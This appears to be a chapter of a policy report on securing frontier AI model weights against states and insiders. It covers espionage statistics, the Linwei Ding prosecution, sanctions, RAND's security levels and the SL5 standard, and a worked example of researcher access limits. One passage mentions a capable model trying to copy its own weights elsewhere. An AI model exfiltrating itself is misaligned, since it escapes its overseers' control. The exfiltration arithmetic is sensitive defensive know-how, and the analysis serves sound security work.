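If a state breaks into a researcher's computer and works through her account, the threat of penalties cannot deter her, because she did not choose to take part and may not know it is happening. The officer who planned the intrusion has committed a crime, but his government approves of it and is unlikely to hand him over.

Penalties can still affect how carefully a researcher looks after her login and laptop. That care helps against an opportunist, such as the unregistered student who, according to a Chinese hospital, used a colleague's login to reach UK Biobank's records. It helps much less against an intelligence service, because fear of penalties won't teach an economist to detect a skilled intrusion. The log will record the intruder's activity under her name, so investigators may suspect her first.

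This risk is greater at home than in a lab with thin clients, because an intruder who controls the researcher's own computer can see everything she sees. Vetting her further would not reduce the risk.

### The worked example without deterrence

The earlier worked example favoured accredited remote access over an unaccredited safe room while H, the harm from a theft relative to a mistake, was below about 67. That result assumed accreditation halved the number of attempted thefts. If it has no effect on them, the service faces one attempt a decade in either setting, and half of the attempts succeed remotely:

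remote access = 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × H = 1 + 0.05H

safe room = 2 + 0.1 × 0.1 × H = 2 + 0.01H

Remote access then has the lower loss only when H is below 25. At H = 1,000, the loss is 51 units a year for remote access and 12 for the safe room.

A real service would face attempts by both ordinary thieves and states. The table assumes that accreditation halves the number of attempts by ordinary thieves and has no effect on the number by states.

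| Share of attempts that come from states | Loss with remote access | Remote access is better while H is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 0.025H | 67 |
| Half | 1 + 0.0375H | 36 |
| All | 1 + 0.05H | 25 |

These figures leave out break-ins to researchers' own computers. Suppose remote access adds one such attempt a decade, which could not happen in the safe room, and half of these attempts succeed. If accreditation also fails to reduce the other thefts, the remote service's loss rises to 1 + 0.1H, and it is better than the safe room only if H is below about 11.

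Accreditation may make it harder for a state to act through a researcher. A recruit with unexplained income might fail a background investigation, and a state might prefer an easier target elsewhere. But a public register of accredited researchers can also help a recruiter identify people worth approaching.

### The record of American spies

Herbig's 209 cases, drawn from public sources, are people whom American authorities convicted of espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, or against whom there was clear evidence. The table groups them by when their offences began.

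| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Held a security clearance at the start | 51 | 50 | 37 | 138 |
| Main motive was money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Main motive was loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Main motive was coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Failed to pass any information | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Passed information for less than a year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 |
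| Passed information for one to five years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 |
| Passed information for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |
| Received a life sentence | 11 | 6 | 4 | 21 |

About two-thirds held a clearance when they began spying. Higher-level clearances require a more thorough investigation than British accreditation or special sworn status does. Clearances may still be useful, since people with access to secrets usually have one, millions of Americans have held one without becoming spies, and the figures exclude anyone whom investigators turned away. But passing an investigation clearly did not guarantee loyalty. Of the 62 people without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice with access to secrets.

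Of the 155 people who passed information, three-quarters did so for at least a year. Unlike a spy who delivers documents month after month, someone stealing model weights needs to succeed only once, so identifying them after a year would be far too late.

The share of spies with long careers fell from 37% among those who began before 1980 to 18% among those who began after 1989. Herbig calls this heartening for counter-espionage, but part of the fall may come from how cases entered the data. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the data omit anyone who began in 2000 and escaped detection.

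The punishments varied widely. Of the 66 people who began after 1989 and whose sentences Herbig records, 31 received less than five years in prison or no prison time, while four received life. Severe penalties did not always deter people who knew about them. In November 2000 the FBI agent Robert Hanssen reminded his Russian handlers that helping them could now bring the death penalty, "so I do take some risk". He had been passing secrets off and on for about 15 years.

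Supervision may also help detect spies. Surveillance and tips made up roughly three-fifths of the known ways investigators found spies. Some tips may have come from defectors or foreign agencies, but others depend on a colleague noticing something odd, which is less likely when a researcher works at home.

All 209 people are spies the authorities discovered. Careful spies are probably under-represented, as are those whose cases the government kept secret. The data also leave out people who considered spying and decided against it, so they cannot show how many the penalties deterred. They do show that some people spied despite vetting and severe penalties.

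### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole documents about the company's AI chips and the software that coordinates them. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* reports that he copied more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began to found another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

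In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction on economic espionage charges involving AI. To show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, prosecutors relied partly on his application to a government talent plan in Shanghai, in which he said he would help China reach an international level in computing power. They also presented evidence that he meant to help two government-controlled companies.

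In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, dismissed the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence about the Chinese government but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China is not the same as the Chinese government.

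Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The government is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

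A researcher who read about this case would have little reason to expect the 15-year maximum sentence for economic espionage. Prosecutors had shown that Ding took the files and had links to Chinese companies, but they still could not convince the judge of a connection to the state. They would face the same problem if a government bought weights through a private company.

Other thieves have received longer sentences. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, transferred more than 3,600 files from a company that developed sensors for detecting missiles. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the Justice Department.

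Ding, Gong and Williams all had legitimate access, but as employees rather than visiting researchers, and none of them is known to have taken a model's weights. Their cases are still a reasonable guide to how courts would treat an outside evaluator who did, because the same trade-secret law would apply, but they are weak evidence of how often such thefts happen.

### What penalties still achieve

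Convicting one spy can help investigators find others. After her arrest, Montes agreed to cooperate, and the FBI learned about Velazquez from her. Tai Shen Kuo, the businessman who passed Bergersen's information to China, was sentenced to more than 15 years. A court later cut this to five, partly because he had helped convict another of his sources. A long maximum sentence makes such bargains possible, since a spy facing only a few months would have little to gain from cooperating.

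Prosecutors can also charge recruiters who work inside the country. The Justice Department's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents of the People’s Republic* (2026) reports that courts sentenced two men in October 2026 for acting as agents of China in a case about recruiting US military personnel. A government that loses its recruiters has to replace them or approach researchers from abroad, which may make it harder to win their trust.

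Penalties also support vetting by making it risky to lie on the forms. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command, had to disclose his contacts with foreigners. He was having an affair with a Chinese graduate student and passing her secrets, and he changed her name on the form to a man's. The duty to disclose did not stop him, but such a duty can give investigators a false statement to find, and that may be easier to prove than espionage.

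These are good reasons to have criminal penalties for stealing weights in addition to supervision, but most of them are of little help to a developer that has removed supervision. Cooperation and prosecution begin after someone has discovered the theft, and by then the buyer may already be running the model.

### Deterring the government behind the theft

The government that recruited a researcher keeps the weights even if she goes to prison. If it considers her expendable, the prospect of her punishment will hardly deter it. Deterring the government requires penalties against the government itself, such as sanctions, the expulsion of its intelligence officers or public criminal charges against them.

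Governments usually blame a whole country or agency for a cyberattack, but the American indictments examined by the Carnegie Endowment (2019) all named individuals. In October 2018, the Justice Department charged seven Russian military intelligence officers with hacking the international chemical weapons watchdog and the World Anti-Doping Agency. The United States has charged hackers from countries including China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria (*Persistent Enforcement*, 2020). A charged officer who stays at home is unlikely to stand trial, but can no longer travel safely to many countries.

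The most encouraging example is from 2015, when China arrested several hackers on a US-supplied list just before President Xi Jinping visited Washington. The two governments then reached an understanding on cyber-espionage. The Cipher Brief attributes the arrests to the threat of sanctions and says earlier indictments contributed to the pressure on China. It also warns that a few quiet months did not mean that China had changed its strategy.

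A taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that the practical effect of sanctions was highly uneven, according to Computer Weekly. RUSI researcher Gonzalo Saiz said that sanctions would not deter all malicious activity but could raise costs and complicate operations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals* reports limited evidence that the EU's cyber sanctions have caused major financial disruption.

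Friedman (2026), in *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare*, makes a stronger case for these measures. He argues that the deterrent effect of sanctions and prosecutions builds up as they raise costs, expose the people involved and restrict their networks, so judging them one incident at a time misses much of it. Chatham House similarly describes Western measures against Russia's hackers as a way to make proxies more expensive to recruit and keep.

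Higher costs probably lead governments to drop some operations, but a government short of money or agents would give up its least valuable targets first, and the weights of a frontier model would be among the last. Restrictions can also increase the motive for theft, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips or models has more to gain from stealing them.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns hacking. Expelling intelligence officers from an embassy may work better against recruitment, since foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87 recruited spies in Herbig's data. Expulsions would not stop a handler who never worked at the embassy. Outsiders also rarely learn which operations a government has abandoned.

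A government can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, which gives them one advantage over espionage charges. In February 2026 the State Department used a law against trade-secret theft for the first time, sanctioning the Russian broker in the Williams case, its owner and an affiliated company (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). In October it sanctioned Ding's company and four other Chinese businesses, although the judge had dismissed the espionage counts two months earlier. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes the targets as his business network.

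China's commerce ministry condemned the US sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions applied to companies, not the Chinese government, and came 34 months after Ding downloaded the files. Stolen weights could lose all their advantage in that time, since Anthropic expected rivals to match its hacking model within a year.

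## Which controls security frameworks keep against states

Penalties do little to deter a government, so a developer has to decide which attackers to keep out and what that would take. Most discussions of this question use a scale introduced in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND asks for stricter vetting as attackers become more capable, but never relaxes the physical controls in return.

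### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND grades attackers by the resources behind a single operation and matches a security level to each grade. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers in the lowest three grades.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
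| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The SL3 figures describe a syndicate. An insider has far less money and help but already has access. A disgruntled researcher acting alone therefore belongs at SL3, while one working for a foreign intelligence service belongs at SL4 or SL5. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations.

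RAND also estimated how likely each method is to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. An operation counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker did not obtain them.

| Method | Syndicates and insiders | Routine state operations | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading someone | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
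| Extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing a candidate in a job | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

These are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Criminals and states differ most in their ability to place candidates, who may arrive with a clean record.

### What RAND asks of people and places

The table shows the main requirements at the three highest levels. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

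| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and care of staff | Background checks for all; extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights | A reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel; occasional integrity tests | Bodyguards and counter-intelligence support for people with sensitive access |
| Who may reach the weights | At most 50 people directly, and 20 who can make copies | No third parties | Nobody alone |
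| Building | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines | Guards and electronic systems that stop even a pair of people entering without further approval | Several armed guards at all times |
| Devices | Monthly searches for unauthorised devices | No phones, laptops or memory sticks in or near the protected area | Frequent inspection of every machine for tampering |
| Connections | Interfaces that make copying difficult | Hardware that limits output, for instance to 5% of the weights a year | A completely isolated network, except for essential public services |

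RAND would supervise most closely the same people it would vet most thoroughly. At SL5, even an engineer who has passed every check may not work on the system without another authorised person present. Bodyguards address a different weakness by making it harder to threaten an honest employee.

RAND also includes deterrence, at SL3. It suggests telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights and will prosecute tampering aggressively, and having them sign a statement to that effect. This is part of an insider-threat programme that also trains colleagues to report suspicious behaviour. In almost 40% of the convictions that one US Defense Department study examined, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

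RAND adds controls instead of trading them because, it argues, extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another, such as physical entry or the recruitment of staff. It also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Culnane and colleagues argued that the Five Safes framework discourages this kind of defence in depth.

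However, RAND's method partly guarantees this result. RAND listed the known attacks, worked out which grade of attacker could carry out each one, and placed the countermeasure at the corresponding level. Under that procedure, higher levels can add countermeasures but not drop any. Nobody tested whether a company with exceptional vetting could manage with fewer guards. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

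RAND does allow one kind of substitution. At SL3, an authorised person can work with the weights in any of three ways:

- through a small set of functions that the security team has checked and believes are hard to misuse;
- with any code she likes, on a system that strictly limits how much data comes out;
- with any code and unlimited output, on an isolated machine in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

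A developer can use a sealed room instead of technical containment, or the reverse, but cannot replace both with vetting. Good interfaces can also reduce the need to restrict who has access. Some experts wanted to cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thought tighter interfaces would ease this disagreement.

### Secrets that fit in someone's head

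Secrets are harder to protect with physical controls when they are ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, extends the scale to the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. Some of these insights fit into a few sentences, so a researcher could memorize one and walk out past the guards. If trust in people could ever replace physical supervision, it would likely be for secrets like these.

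The report puts more weight on controlling staff as the security level rises. At the third level, a developer screens new staff, uses software to flag unusual behaviour and carries out spot checks. At the fourth, staff with the most sensitive access disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and those in powerful roles take compulsory holidays so that a stand-in might notice misuse. Staff also need approval for foreign travel. At the fifth, access may be limited to people with security clearance from a single country, and they may have to live on site.

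But the physical controls also become stricter. The third level bans personal devices from this work and stops outsiders from seeing screens through windows. The fourth adds soundproof rooms, searches of people leaving secure workspaces and shielding against radio signals, and it permits remote work only from approved offices. The fifth forbids remote work on the insights and requires rooms built to the US standard for handling the most sensitive intelligence.

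Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also plan for the possibility that vetting fails. They recommend dividing knowledge into compartments with separate encryption keys, so that an agent a state has placed in the company can learn only one part of it. They consider such agents hard to detect and describe security clearance as a more direct but imperfect defence.

Of the 20 experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproofing and shielding rooms was worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds thought it essential against states. The intelligence veterans may know more about how spies work, or they may be used to such buildings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each developer to decide which insights deserve this protection.

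### Work on reaching SL5

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants to give American developers the option of SL5 within about three years (Thiergart 2025, *Security*, conference talk). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group works with more than 50 participants, including developers, chip suppliers and national security officials. It works on physical and insider security as well as hacking and supply chains.

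Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first standard for SL5. The June update of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and is meant to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It focuses on buildings, hardware and staffing because these take years to plan. A developer that relied on vetting and later wanted physical supervision could not quickly build the rooms for it.

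In her talk, Thiergart made something close to the substitution argument in reverse. She said that American AI companies employ a very high proportion of foreign technical staff, some of them irreplaceable, and that US security clearances take too long for the industry. She therefore wanted physical, digital and supply-chain controls strong enough to compensate for a workforce that the government has not cleared. On this view, strict containment lets a company employ people it has less assurance about. She also argued for containment because a capable model might try to copy its own weights elsewhere.

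RAND expected SL5 to need government help, and others have made similar arguments. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort to reach it. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat developers' security as a national responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions.

### Which attackers developers plan for

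Developers' own safety policies have excluded determined states from the threats they cover. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set a security standard for models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies, most insider threats and states that hack indiscriminately. It excluded states that specifically target the company, including those that compromise an insider, so it would not have covered an evaluator recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

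METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the EU's code of practice. METR sets the goals of SL3 as the minimum and asks for more when a model poses greater risks.

Even SL3 may be slightly beyond the leading companies. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as placing both below it. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving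 towards SL3. Progress since then looks modest, though both assessments are informal.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from American intelligence agencies. This fits RAND's advice for SL4, which calls for at least ten security staff with first-hand experience of state-level hacking. Former intelligence staff can help a company recognise an attempt to recruit its researchers, but the company still needs the isolated network and the guarded rooms.

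### What strict security costs outside research

Some research becomes difficult well before SL5. RAND noted that popular software for studying a model's internals fails the SL3 benchmark because it gives the user full access to the weights. At SL4, RAND would bar all third-party access to the weights. Outside connections would pass through special hardware that accepts simple requests for answers and, if necessary, for further training. Outsiders could still test the model's behavior but could hardly study its internals.

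SL5's isolated networks would, in principle, suit research on model internals, because people inside can work directly with the weights. Engineers have not yet established whether the planned hardware, which would check that a machine runs only approved tasks, can handle such open-ended work.

Nationality rules would also exclude foreign evaluators. At the top security level for algorithmic insights, only people cleared by one country have access, and the insights are not routinely shared with foreign staff or governments. An American developer that followed this rule could not routinely share its most sensitive methods with the UK AI Security Institute, however carefully the institute vets its evaluators. The rule covers methods, but it could also affect research on weights, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

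Universities would struggle with the remaining controls. Few academics work in a building that meets intelligence standards, so most would have to travel to the developer's site, perhaps for months. At the fourth level for insights, the developer would also review staff papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive areas. If the developer applied that rule to visiting researchers, it could delay an embarrassing finding by calling it a security risk.

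The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed that the strictest measures would be costly, but not on whether the secrets were worth it. Thiergart called the usual government approach to compartments prohibitively expensive for AI companies, and doubted that engineers would agree to move to the desert to live beside a data centre.

### Matching controls to the model and the access

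A developer can limit these burdens by reserving the strictest controls for the models and kinds of access that need them. RAND's recommendations do not cover models whose weights are not critical to secure, and RAND saw no value in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. The table outlines how a developer might choose controls based on a model's capability and the depth of access, loosely following RAND's levels.

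| Access | Open models are about as capable | Theft would mainly attract criminals | A state would make theft a priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Ordinary account | Identity check and logs | Identity check, logs and tighter limits |
| Restricted interface | Remote, after training | Remote, with vetting and capped output | On site, with vetting and capped output |
| Weights within reach | Remote, under contract | Sealed room, with regular screening | Staff only, at an isolated site and never alone |

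Vetting and physical supervision both become stricter from left to right and from top to bottom. The main difficulty is deciding which column a new model belongs in, since a developer may not know what it can do until outsiders have studied it. It would be safer to start on the right and relax the controls as evidence comes in, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

### An academic with two kinds of access

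Suppose a university researcher wants to find out how a frontier model represents deception. The model's weights take up one terabyte, and its developer works at SL3.

The researcher begins with an interface that lets her run any code near the weights but limits how much data she can take out. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month. If the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, its activations for one token take up two megabytes. Her monthly quota would cover the activations for about 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words of text. She therefore has to do her analysis on the developer's machines and take away only the results, much as OpenSAFELY's users do with health records.

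At one gigabyte a month, she would need 83 years to copy the weights. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, since a thief could take a compressed version or only some of the model. That cuts the time to about eight years, or to two months if 50 researchers with the same quota pooled their output. RAND also suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights a year, which for this model would leave each of the 50 researchers less than 17 megabytes a month. That limit and the one-gigabyte quota are compatible only for much larger models or far fewer researchers.

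The researcher can reasonably work from her university if the developer enforces the total limit and counts everything it sends to her screen. Vetting is still useful because she might leak what she learns or lend someone her login, but the limit protects the weights even if the developer misjudged her during vetting.

After a year she wants to use her own software, which needs unrestricted access to the weights. The developer must then admit her to the sealed room as one of at most 50 people and screen her every six months. She leaves her phone at the door and takes notes on paper. Her clean record is encouraging, but it cannot replace the search at the door, because a fingernail-sized memory card can hold a terabyte.

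If a state then targets the model and the developer moves to SL4, the researcher loses direct access because she is a third party. The developer could appoint her as temporary staff, much as the Census Bureau does with its researchers, or have its own engineers run her experiments. Either arrangement would make her less independent of the company she is studying. Once open models had caught up, the developer could let her work with the weights at her university again, even though she would be no more trustworthy than before.
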